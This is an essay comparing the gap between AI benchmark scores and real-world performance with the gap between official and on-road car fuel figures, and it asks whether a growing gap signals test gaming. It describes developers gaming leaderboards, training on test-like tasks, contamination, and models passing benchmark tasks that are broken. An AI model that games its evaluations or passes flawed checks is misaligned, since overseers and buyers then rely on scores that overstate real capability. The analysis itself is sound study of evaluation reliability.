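# The gap between AI benchmark scores and field performance as a warning of evaluation gaming

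## The test result, the field result and the gap between them

Standard tests let buyers and regulators compare products they cannot try themselves. A laboratory test measures how much fuel a new car burns, and a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures how well an AI model repairs software or answers medical questions. Either result is useful only as a guide to how the product performs in use, and it can be a poor guide. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a paper on generative AI in fields such as education, healthcare and software engineering, describes a recurring pattern in which systems do well on benchmarks but then fail to be reliably useful.

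A gap that grows over time is odder. Scores rise with each new model, but users see less improvement than the scores would suggest. Somebody may be gaming the test, but people may also have started to use the product differently, or the test may never have resembled real use. We have only a few years of evidence from AI on how reliably a growing gap indicates gaming, so it helps to look at the fuel use and exhaust emissions of cars, where researchers have tracked such gaps longest.

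The *official score* is the standard test result that a company advertises or a regulator relies on. *Field performance* is how well the same product does in ordinary use. The *performance gap* is the difference between the two, and it means little unless its unit is given.

### How a car gets its official figure

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the European Union, a public authority has to certify it, a step called *type approval*. Nobody can test every car, so samples represent the whole type, as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)*. Laboratories designated by the authority do the testing. In some countries they can do this on the manufacturer's own premises, under supervision, according to a European Commission fact sheet.

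Laboratories measure a car's fuel consumption on rollers. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust, and the rollers apply a force meant to match air and tyre resistance on a real road. The schedule was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until 2017, when the EU began replacing it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which comes closer to real driving. Plug-in hybrids run on either petrol or a rechargeable battery, and a laboratory test can't show how often their owners will plug them in. The official calculation therefore assumes that a certain share of the driving is electric, called the *utility factor*.

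Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry an on-board meter (OBFCM) that records fuel use and distance travelled. The European Environment Agency now has usable records from about 9.9 million cars and vans, so analysts can compare the official figure with the field figure.

### How an AI model gets its benchmark score

A benchmark combines test data with a metric, and a community of researchers agrees to use it to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the EU's Joint Research Centre, adopts roughly this definition. One example is SWE-bench Verified, for some time the usual test of AI programming. It contains 500 problems, each from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model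 receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and it edits the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes if the repair is right, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every test, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

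That percentage depends on several choices about how to run the test. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the independent evaluator Epoch AI says that it writes the instructions, supplies the editing tools, limits how much text the model may read and write, cuts off network access, and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. It leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477. When Epoch AI upgraded its set-up in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

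An AI developer can publish a benchmark score without outside certification. It usually runs the tests itself and reports the results at launch, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. No law requires AI models to have anything like a car's on-board fuel meter.

### Why the scores attract pressure

For car makers the pressure is largely financial. The EU sets each manufacturer a target for the average CO2 emissions of its new cars, and compliance depends on the official values, not on what the cars emit on the road. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer that misses its target owes €95 for every gram per kilometre of excess, multiplied by the number of new cars it registered that year, so an excess of one gram across a million cars costs €95 million. Before the EU let manufacturers average their results over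 2025 to 2027, Volkswagen warned analysts that it might owe more than $1.5 billion for 2025, ESG Today reported in *EU Lawmakers Adopt Rules Giving Automakers More Time to Meet Emissions Targets*. Many European countries also base car taxes on the official figure, and buyers see it in brochures. A reduction that appears only in the laboratory is therefore worth as much to the manufacturer as one that also appears on the road, and it may cost much less to achieve.

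AI developers face no such fine. They stand to gain attention, customers and research money, all of which benchmarks have influenced for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped to dry up funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 revived the field. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulation can reverse the incentive. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models count as a systemic risk, so a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties might prefer a low score.

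Developers have become good at raising benchmark scores. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert remarks that it is much clearer how to do this than how to build meaningful benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%, so if the estimate is right, some of the passes must have come from broken tasks.

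The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law predicts that a targeted measure will become less reliable, but not how soon or in what way.

### Gaming, overfitting, contamination and task mismatch

*Gaming* means raising the official score by means that do not improve field performance, whether or not the rules allow it. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between two anonymous answers, supplies an example. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its organisers had an unstated policy of letting some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Picking the best score works even if all the versions are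 equally good. Every measured score contains some random error, and if 27 equal versions have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average sit about two standard deviations above the true value. Real versions do differ in quality, of course, so some of this picking is ordinary product development. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the same leaderboard. They disclose this.)

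*Overfitting* means fitting a particular test more closely than the ability the test is meant to measure, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports on two models with extra training for software repair, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands-LM-32B. Both did worse than their base models on several other coding benchmarks, where they failed to follow instructions.

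*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench problems come from public code, which developers also use to train their models. When OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce details of certain problems or of the human-written fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares contamination to a student receiving the questions before an exam. Contamination may be accidental, but it is gaming if the developer included the questions to raise the score.

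With *task mismatch*, the test may be run honestly, but its tasks differ from those people bring to the product. *RealSWE* (2026) gave seven models coding problems in the sparse wording that real users tend to choose, and all seven solved fewer than with the original, fuller descriptions. Medical benchmarks have a similar problem. According to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), one evaluation assumed that users would supply all the relevant information in a single clean message and then follow the model's instructions perfectly.

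Gaming also differs from fraud. Meta's public entry on Chatbot Arena was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please voters, not the version people could download. The rules did not specifically forbid this, as heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected of developers, and they changed the policy. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Meta was gaming loose rules, whereas Volkswagen broke the law with diesel software that weakened emission controls outside the laboratory. The difference matters a great deal to a court, but it cannot be seen in a performance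 gap, because both practices raise the official score without improving field performance.

### The formula and the choice of unit

For cars the usual formula is

gap = (road use − official value) / official value

A car with an official consumption of 5.0 litres per 100 km that burns 6.0 on the road has a gap of (6.0 − 5.0) / 5.0, or 20%. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives real figures from on-board meters. Petrol cars registered in 2021 averaged 7.89 litres against an official 6.38, a gap of 23.7%. Plug-in hybrids averaged 5.94 litres against 1.69, a gap of 252%. The hybrids' gap is almost three times the petrol cars' gap in litres but more than ten times as large in percent, because the hybrids' official value is so small. A lower official value can also raise the percentage when the extra fuel stays the same. If the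 official value falls from 5.0 to 4.0 litres and the car still burns one litre more than that, the gap rises from 20% to 25%.

AI scores are already percentages, and higher is better, so the subtraction runs the other way. Suppose a new model improves on an old one both in the test and in use:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | 50% | 60% |
| Field success | 40% | 48% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 12 |
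| Field success divided by official score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Field failures divided by test failures | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The gap grew in percentage points. The ratio of successes stayed the same, and the equivalent of the car formula gives 20% both times, but the ratio of failures got worse. A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. If one in five solutions that pass the test always fails in use, for some reason that never changes, the gap in points widens as scores rise. Near the top of the scale, the gap in points can mislead in the opposite direction. A test score of 95% has almost no room left to rise, so any progress in the field will tend to narrow the gap, however much gaming went into the 95%. Anyone who wants to treat a growing gap as a warning should choose the unit before looking at the data.

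### Level, trend and what a warning must do

A gap has a *level*, its size at one moment, and a *trend*, how that size changes over time. A steady gap of 20% is a nuisance, but buyers and regulators can correct for it. The European Commission expected a gap under the WLTP because a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that affects a car on the road, but it wants to detect any growth in the gap as soon as possible. *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016), a fact sheet from the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), estimates that the gap under the NEDC grew from roughly 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015.

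The size of the gap is easier to establish than its trend. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which changes go in, whether they would accept AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The automatic score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7, so the size of the gap is hardly in doubt. The automatic score also rose faster than the acceptance rate, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. These figures are adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written fixes. Without that adjustment, the trend for the full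 set of models is 15.5 points a year.

A useful early warning has to come before the harm, which for AI might mean before a hospital buys the model or before a developer relies on the score in a safety decision. It also has to catch most cases of gaming and raise few false alarms, which is difficult if gaming is uncommon. For example, if developers had gamed 10 out of 100 scores, and an alarm based on the gap went off for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 honest scores, more than two thirds of the 26 alarms would be false.

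There are three views on how to interpret a growing gap. The first is that it is a sign of gaming, because real improvement should appear in use as well as in the test. Singh and colleagues follow this reasoning when they warn that optimising for a leaderboard can keep widening the gap. The second is that gaps also grow for innocent reasons, such as new kinds of users or harder tasks, so growth alone is weak evidence about anyone's conduct. The third is that investigators should audit the test directly rather than rely on the gap at all, by checking the test's questions, its scoring and the model's training data.

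## The view that a growing gap exposes gaming

A car's official fuel consumption figure is too low because the laboratory test leaves out hills, headwinds and impatient drivers. It leaves them out every year, so the gap between official and actual consumption should stay roughly the same as long as the test and the driving do. If the gap grows year after year, someone has probably found a way to improve the test result without improving consumption on the road.

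Many people concluded that the growing gap between European cars' official and real-world fuel consumption exposed gaming. In *Mind the Gap!*, the campaign group Transport & Environment blamed lax procedures that let car makers manipulate the tests. Fortune made the same accusation in a 2016 article titled *Europe's Carmakers Are Cheating More and More on Their Fuel Claims*. The evidence of gaming is unusually good in this case, which supports the view better than any other.

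### Two ICCT series with the same slope

The ICCT has published two long series on the gap for new European cars under the NEDC, and their figures are easy to mix up.

In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) pooled records of about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including websites where drivers log their fuel use, fuel-card companies, leasing fleets and motoring magazines. The gap was about 8% for cars from 2001, about 40% for 2016 and 39% for 2017. An earlier edition (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) gave figures a point or two higher for 2001 and 2016 because the ICCT revises its data.

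The narrower series uses only Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel purchases and the distance they have driven. The gap in this series was 4% in 2001 and peaked at around 37% in 2016, according to *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). It is lower than in the broader series mainly because most of the site's users own their cars. The broader series gives half the weight to company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel and spend more time at motorway speeds. In 2017 the gap was 42% for company cars and 36% for private ones.

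The Spritmonitor.de data also leave out plug-in hybrids, a few of which can distort an average. In the sample from one Spanish source, they made up about 1% of the cars and typically had gaps above 300%. Data processing also affects the results. Díaz and colleagues weight each car by the number of registrations and discard outliers by their own rule. Tietge and colleagues had calculated a gap of 7% for 2001 from the same website.

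The growth hardly depends on any of this. It is about 32 percentage points in the broader series and 33 in the narrower one.

Could the drivers have changed? The Touring Club Schweiz, a Swiss motoring association, supplies a useful check. It drives about 20 popular models a year for some 3,000 km each, and says that neither the driver nor the driving style has changed since it began in 1996. Its gap still went from roughly zero to 35% in two decades. Twenty cars a year is a small sample and the results jump about, but nobody can blame this rise on the customers. (The manufacturers supply the cars, so they are unlikely to be bad ones.)

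The gap also tends to jump when a manufacturer launches a new generation of a model or gives one a major facelift. A redesign changes the car and its official fuel figure, but it doesn't make all the owners start driving differently. This suggests that the growth comes from the car or its test. It doesn't yet show gaming, because a redesign also brings new equipment, which could widen the gap too.

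The gap stopped growing after 2015, and Tietge and colleagues list several possible reasons. Manufacturers had met their 2015 target two years early and the next was years away, so they had little reason to push the official figures down further. They may also have launched fewer new models while they waited for the WLTP, run out of ways to game the test, or become more careful under scrutiny. Buyers were also turning away from diesels, which had larger gaps in the ICCT's data.

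### Twenty-four million fill-ups

The economists Reynaert and Sallee (2019) make the most careful version of the argument in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*. They used records from Travelcard, a Dutch fuel-card company whose customers mostly drive cars that their employers provide and fuel. At the pump, the driver swipes the card and types in the odometer reading, and the system records the date, place, number plate and litres. The records cover 66 million fuel stops between January 2004 and May 2015. Drivers often mistype their mileage, so the economists removed unreliable entries, which left 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers in more than 2,500 types of car.

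For each fill-up they applied the usual gap formula, with

road consumption = litres bought / kilometres since the last fill-up × 100

On average, drivers added 45 litres per stop after 671 km, or 6.7 litres per 100 km. If the car's official value were 5.0, that stop would count as a 34% gap. Single stops are noisy. For example, a driver who only half fills an empty tank looks very economical that time and very wasteful the next. But the average driver made 134 stops, so much of this noise evens out.

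They then grouped the cars by release year, the year a version first appeared in the data. For cars released between 1998 and 2006, the gap varied between 12% and 20%. By 2014 it had reached almost 55%. Official consumption had dropped from 6.2 litres in 2006 to less than 4, but road consumption had dropped only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9.

Averages like these can mislead if the mix of cars or drivers changes, so Reynaert and Sallee ran a regression. In words, it is

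gap = release year + fuel type + model + yearly distance + date of driving + age + random error

Each term is an estimated contribution to the gap. The release-year term measures how many percentage points larger the gap is for cars of that year than for the oldest cars, after accounting for the other terms. If the gap had grown only because more people bought diesels, the fuel term would account for the growth and the release-year terms would stay flat.

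Reynaert and Sallee could separate the effect of release year from that of date because they saw cars of different ages on the road at the same time. Cars from 2008 and 2009 were driven in the same weather and traffic and at the same fuel prices in 2010, so any difference between them must have another cause. But a car's age is the date minus its release year, so no regression can estimate all three effects without a further assumption. Reynaert and Sallee assumed that the gap did not change between release years before 2006, which let them use the older cars to measure the effect of ageing.

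| Release year | No controls | Controls for model, fuel, distance and date | Controls including age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.7 | 4.2 | baseline |
| 2007 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 2009 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| 2010 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| 2012 | 35.2 | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| 2014 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 33.7 |

The controls lower the 2014 figure only slightly, from 42.7 points to 40.7. Including age lowers it to 33.7. The standard errors are between 2.5 and 3.7 points, so chance can't explain a rise of this size. Typing errors at the pump can't explain it either, because the economists got 46.3 points when they used only each driver's first and last odometer readings, where a mistake matters less. The gap also grew when they measured it in litres, so the rise is not just an arithmetic result of the shrinking official value.

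### The timing

Before 2007 no binding European rule depended on a car's official fuel consumption. That year the EU announced its CO2 standard, which became law in 2009 and took effect in stages from 2012 to 2015. No manufacturer met the standard when the EU announced it, and if their cars had stayed the same, manufacturers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. France and Spain also tied car taxes or subsidies to official emissions in 2008, followed by Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

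The NEDC had been in official use for roughly a decade before the carbon rules arrived, and the gap had been fairly steady. The gap grew sharply after the result became worth a great deal of money, though the test stayed the same.

Reynaert and Sallee's economic model shows why the policy should have this effect. A manufacturer goes on gaming until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

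h′(g) = λD − (p − c + λ)(1 − α)βD′

The left side is the cost of slightly more gaming, and the right side adds up two benefits. The first, λD, is the value of making the standard easier to meet, which is λ per car times the number of cars sold, D. The second is the profit from extra sales to buyers who believe the official figure. It depends on the profit per car (p − c + λ), the lifetime cost of fuel (β) and how strongly sales respond to cost (D′, a negative number, so the term adds to the total). Buyers see through a share α of the gaming. If α is 1, the extra sales disappear but λD remains, so gaming a regulated test can be profitable even if it fools no customer. Without a binding standard, λ is zero. In the economists' simulations, introducing a binding standard roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

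The timing doesn't fit perfectly. The gap was already rising slowly for cars released in 2004 and 2005, and the estimate for 2007 is more than eight points with the main controls, although manufacturers must have designed those cars before the announcement. Perhaps they anticipated the rules, since the industry had spent about ten years under voluntary targets. But the steep rise starts with 2009 cars, about when one would expect it.

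Reynaert and Sallee estimate from the growth of the gap that around 65% of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the policy began were false. German data over a longer period show a similar pattern. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that official emissions fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%. "False" here means that the savings did not appear on the road, whatever the reason, so the 65% measures gaming only if gaming caused the gap to grow.

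### What the rules allowed

Manufacturers had the means to game the laboratory test. It is preceded by a *coast-down* test, in which a driver brings the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and lets it roll. The faster the car slows, the greater its resistance from air and tyres, and the laboratory sets its rollers to match. A car that rolls unusually well on the track therefore faces less resistance in the laboratory.

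The NEDC rules did not expressly forbid manufacturers from modifying the cars they submitted for testing. Reynaert and Sallee, drawing partly on media and industry accounts, describe firms that taped over bodywork seams, removed side mirrors and roof racks, over-inflated the tyres and took out optional equipment to save weight. *From Laboratory to Road International* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2017), a comparison of four car markets, lists further methods. Testers could bake or shave the tyres, open the brake calipers to stop the pads dragging, and pick a track with a smooth, hard surface. In the laboratory, they could exploit the instruments' tolerances and use special driving techniques. Engineers could also tune an engine to run best at exactly the speeds and accelerations in the test schedule.

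Few people were in a position to object. Manufacturers paid the testing companies, which competed with one another for the work. The resistance figures from the coast-down test were confidential, and regulators did not verify them. Neither the European Commission nor the member states could fine a manufacturer for a misleading result.

Independent laboratories repeated some of the coast-down tests and measured higher resistance than the manufacturers had submitted, which suggests that manufacturers did use the opportunities the test gave them. In their 2019 report, Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these low resistance figures account for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in testing account for more than half. TNO (2016), a Dutch research organisation, divided the gap into four parts of similar size: conditions and use on the road, factors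 that the test leaves out, optimised testing within the permitted limits, and technology suited specifically to the NEDC. Only the last two parts had grown since 2007.

Taping up a test car is clearly gaming. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stands still, is harder to classify because it saves some fuel on the road but considerably more in the test. A manufacturer that fits one because of the test improves the car but also widens the gap between test and road fuel consumption.

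### The smaller gap in the United States

If weak supervision let the European gap grow, the gap should have grown less in a country with stricter supervision. The United States roughly fits this pattern. Tietge and colleagues compared fuel use on the road there with the laboratory values that count towards the fuel-economy standards, and found that the gap grew from 14% in 2001 to 31% in 2014, while the European gap grew from about 8% to 37%. In China, which used the European test and had little independent checking, the gap grew from 11% to 25% in the six years from 2008 to 2014.

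The ICCT gives much of the credit to American enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats about 15% of manufacturers' tests before a model goes on sale, publishes the resistance figures and checks them on cars in use. Manufacturers must also test customers' cars after about 16,000 and 80,000 km, and the agency runs surprise checks. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty for using inaccurate resistance figures. The ICCT found that American manufacturers' resistance figures came much closer to independent measurements than European ones did, and attributed this to enforcement rather than a better coast-down procedure. The American gap grew slightly more slowly after the standards for cars began to tighten in 2011, whereas the European gap grew faster once there was a standard to meet.

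This comparison supports the case against European manufacturers but fits poorly with the general rule that a growing gap means gaming. The American gap more than doubled, and Tietge and colleagues found no clear evidence that manipulation caused it. They attribute about a fifth of the increase to the arithmetic effect of falling official values, and roughly two percentage points of the gap to the ethanol in American petrol. Most of the growth has no agreed explanation. Some of it may well come from cars designed with the test in mind, which other researchers have suggested but have not been able to establish.

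If the American rise of 17 points is what happens under close supervision, weaker supervision would account for only about 12 of the 29 points in Europe. This estimate is crude because the two markets use different tests and more than half of new European cars in 2014 were diesels, compared with 1% of American ones. Still, it is a reason not to treat the whole European rise as gaming.

Someone watching only for a growing gap could also miss gaming, as Japan shows. The gap there was large but grew more slowly than in Europe or the United States, from 37% in 2001 to 46% in 2014, although the sample is small. In 2016 it emerged that Mitsubishi had manipulated its coast-down tests for decades, which improved its fuel-economy results by as much as 5 to 10%. A trick that a manufacturer repeats every year makes the gap larger but doesn't make it keep growing.

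### Gaming as what is left over

An economist would ideally compare manufacturers that had a reason to game with others that had none. Reynaert and Sallee explain why the European standard did not allow this. The EU phased it in over eight years, so there was no sudden change to study. It applied to each manufacturer's average, which gave every firm a reason to improve all its models. The EU also allowed heavier cars to emit more and let manufacturers pool their results, which made the pressure on firms more equal. No manufacturer already met the standard when the EU announced it, so none could serve as a comparison group.

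Gaming is easier to study under some other policies. Japan's fuel standard has thresholds, and a manufacturer has more reason to game the test for a car just short of a threshold than for one already past it. Reynaert and Sallee cite work by Tanaka that compares the gaps on either side of these thresholds and finds evidence of gaming. For Europe, they had to work by elimination, accounting for the explanations they could measure and attributing the remaining rise in the gap to gaming. In the same summary, they describe "very strong evidence of substantial gaming" and acknowledge that the evidence is "suggestive", adding that they "cannot think of any plausible alternative explanation".

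Ruling out other explanations works well for those that involve drivers. One is the *rebound effect*, in which people drive less carefully because their new car is cheap to run. Reynaert and Sallee reasoned that if this explained the gap, it should be larger and grow faster for diesels, which are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars. They found no such pattern, though the ICCT did find larger gaps for diesels, which weakens this check. In the ICCT's data, economical drivers have a gap about nine points smaller than average drivers, but the mix of driving styles stayed much the same over the years, and the gap grew for every kind of driver.

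Changes in the cars are harder to eliminate. The release-year terms capture every difference between a 2014 car and a 1998 one, whether or not anyone intended it to affect the test. By 2017 almost every new car had air conditioning and an elaborate entertainment system. Both use energy on the road but are off during the laboratory test. Controlling for model does not remove this effect, because later generations of the same model gained the equipment too. Reynaert concludes elsewhere that manufacturers responded to the standard with both new technology and gaming.

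The policy may also have changed who drove which car. When Dutch taxes began to favour low official emissions in 2010, some fast motorway drivers may have swapped a large car for a small one with a low official rating. Reynaert and Sallee acknowledge that links between driving style and choice of car could affect their results. Such switching can't be the main explanation, since the gap also grew in other countries and in the Swiss tests, where driving did not change. But it would have started at the same time as the incentive to game, so timing alone is not enough to distinguish their effects.

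Reynaert and Sallee also found that the gap grew at all ten of the largest brands in the data, while the spread between types of car did not widen. This finding, too, has two possible explanations. They think the whole industry learned the same tricks, which is plausible because a method for preparing one test car works for the next. But a shared outside cause, such as the spread of air conditioning, could also raise the gap across the industry at once. If the gap had grown much faster at a few brands than at the rest, it would have pointed more clearly to those companies' conduct.

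On balance, the accusation against European manufacturers looks right, at least for a large part of the gap's growth. The repeated coast-down tests and the known methods make it convincing, together with the gap's sharp growth when the stakes rose. The change of test also fits. Dornoff and colleagues report that for cars built in 2018, the gap was 32.7% under the NEDC and 7.7% under the WLTP. Investigators could use the growing gap to decide where to look and to estimate how much fuel was at stake. Without the other evidence, they would have faced the American puzzle.

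### The same view of AI benchmarks

Software developers now hear much the same argument about AI. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, argues that AI companies direct their training towards the benchmarks customers watch, because customers choose models by their scores. Contamination grows with each generation of models. Companies also train on tasks in the same form as the test, such as SWE-bench's bug reports, whereas a customer may want a new feature built from three in-house libraries. The model therefore improves faster at the benchmark's kind of task than at the customer's.

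Mastykarz argues that benchmark scores rise faster than results in practice because part of the improvement is real and part is "format-specific optimization". A drawing in the article shows two diverging lines, with the space between them labelled "optimization pressure", but it is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. The article also mentions task mismatch, which would produce a gap even if no company had optimised for benchmarks.

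The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes how such optimisation works in a review of the year, reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). A benchmark needs answers that a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of check in training, where the model attempts tasks and its successful attempts are reinforced. Teams therefore build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. "Training on the test set is a new art form," Karpathy writes. The training data need not contain any of the actual test questions, so a search for contamination could find nothing. The closest equivalent in a car is the engine tuned to the speeds of the test schedule, which may also run a little better on the road.

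Some people inside the industry have noticed the gap without attributing it to gaming. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it confusing that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". But economic impact is a loose measure of field performance, because it also depends on how quickly companies adopt a model and reorganise their work around it. Eliminating gaming would not speed up either process.

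Reynaert and Sallee's model suggests that most benchmarks differ from cars in that λ is zero, because no regulator counts the score. An AI company therefore gains from an inflated score only as far as customers, investors or reporters take it seriously. They have so far, but the pressure to inflate scores could ease if they stopped.

The larger difference is that benchmarks seldom have results from before developers had a reason to game them. Researchers could see how the CO2 standard affected the NEDC because they had years of results from before the standard, when much less depended on the test. Developers usually start competing on a new benchmark as soon as it matters enough for anyone to report the scores, so there is no earlier gap to compare with the current one.

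## The view that gaps grow without any gaming

Reynaert and Sallee attributed to gaming any growth in the gap that they could not otherwise explain. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much other factors can explain, which for cars is quite a lot. Cold weather, traffic jams, passengers and air conditioning all raise fuel use on the road, whether or not the carmaker gamed the test.

### How large an honest gap can be

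*Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* (Fontaras, Zacharof and Ciuffo, 2017) compiles the published measurements of these effects for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| Condition on the road | Extra fuel | Change over the years |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instead of normal driving | about 25% | little, in the ICCT's data |
| Congested instead of free-flowing roads | about 26% | unclear |
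| Average speed of 18 km/h instead of the test's 33 km/h | 40% (diesel), 60% (petrol) | unclear |
| Cold starts at European temperatures | about 3% over a year | hardly any |
| Air conditioning | about 5% over a year | more cars have it |
| Passengers and luggage (95 kg) | 5 to 7% | fewer people per car |
| Lights, heaters and electronics | about 5% | rising |

The rows can't be added up to a total, because few people drive both aggressively and in heavy traffic all year. Fontaras and colleagues therefore worked out a typical case, an average car of 2015 with official emissions of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre. They attributed 18 grams to the loose rules and tolerances of the NEDC, so a stricter test would have given 138. Weight, air resistance and tyres added 10.4 grams, cold starts 4.1, electrical equipment 5.9, hills 3.5 and air conditioning 5.9. That makes about 168 grams, or 40% above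 the official value. If the official value had been 138, the gap would still have been (168 − 138) / 138, or 22%.

They left traffic out of this sum because it can raise or lower the result. The same car might emit 143 grams on free-flowing roads at moderate speeds and 193 in heavy traffic or at very high speeds, so the gap could be anything from 19% to 61%. All these figures are rough, because for most of the conditions the studies' estimates differed by about as much as the typical effect. Komnos, Tsiakmakis and colleagues (2022) later put the effect of the certification procedure at only 6%, which would mean that ordinary driving explains even more of the gap.

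### Conditions that changed and conditions that did not

Defenders of the gaming view can reply that a condition can explain a growing gap only if it is also changing in a way that widens the gap. Europe already had hills and winters in 2001, so their presence alone can't explain why the gap has grown since then.

Some of the conditions in the table fail this check. In Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the average number of people in a car fell from 1.75 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2003. Emptier cars are lighter, so this trend should have narrowed the gap slightly.

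Air conditioning and electrical equipment could have widened the gap, but only by a limited amount. If no car had had either in 2001 and every car had both by 2015, the gap would have grown by about 10 percentage points, based on estimates by Fontaras and colleagues, compared with 32 in the ICCT's broader series. The true contribution of this equipment must be smaller, because many cars already had air conditioning in 2001.

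The weakness in this reply is that a condition that never changes can still widen the gap if the car changes. Stop-start systems, for example, save fuel in the NEDC, which includes a lot of standing still, but save none on a motorway. By 2013, 43% of new petrol cars and 55% of new diesels in the EU had one. Neither motorways nor the test had changed, but as more cars got the system, official consumption fell faster than consumption on the road.

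TNO thought that much of the progress on the official test came from real improvements that saved drivers less fuel than the official figures suggested. Engineers reduced losses inside the engine and improved cold starts, which matter a great deal in a short, gentle laboratory test but less than other factors when a full car travels at a steady high speed in cold weather. TNO thought that air conditioning and specially prepared test cars contributed less to the gap.

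Fontaras and colleagues accept that no laboratory test can match the road, but they want the difference to stay stable. They give two main reasons why it did not. The first, which requires no gaming, is that technologies and driving habits have different effects in the laboratory and on the road. The second is that manufacturers gamed the test by learning to exploit its margins.

### The ratio effect

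Part of the growth can also come from arithmetic, because the same extra fuel is a larger percentage of a smaller official value. An extra 1.0 litre per 100 km is a 14% gap when the official value is 7.0 litres and a 25% gap when it is 4.0 litres.

Fontaras and colleagues cite a pair of American tests that come close to this example. With the air conditioning on at 35 °C, fuel consumption rose from 10.7 to 14.7 litres per 100 km in a conventional car and from 2.77 to 6.57 in a small hybrid. The increases were nearly the same in litres, 4.0 and 3.8, but amounted to 37% for the conventional car and 137% for the hybrid.

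The ratio effect explains only about a quarter of the European growth. In the Dutch fuel-card data, the early gap of 12% to 20% amounted to roughly one litre. If that litre had stayed constant while the official value fell to just under 4 litres, the gap would have reached about 25%, but it reached almost 55%. Even a quarter is probably too high, because a more efficient engine also needs less fuel to run the air conditioning.

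An AI model's error rate in use can grow relative to its error rate on a test even when the difference between them stays the same. If a model fails 20% of test tasks and 25% of tasks in use, it fails 1.25 times as often in use. If both rates fall by 15 points, to 5% and 10%, the difference is still five points, but the model fails twice as often in use as on the test.

### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

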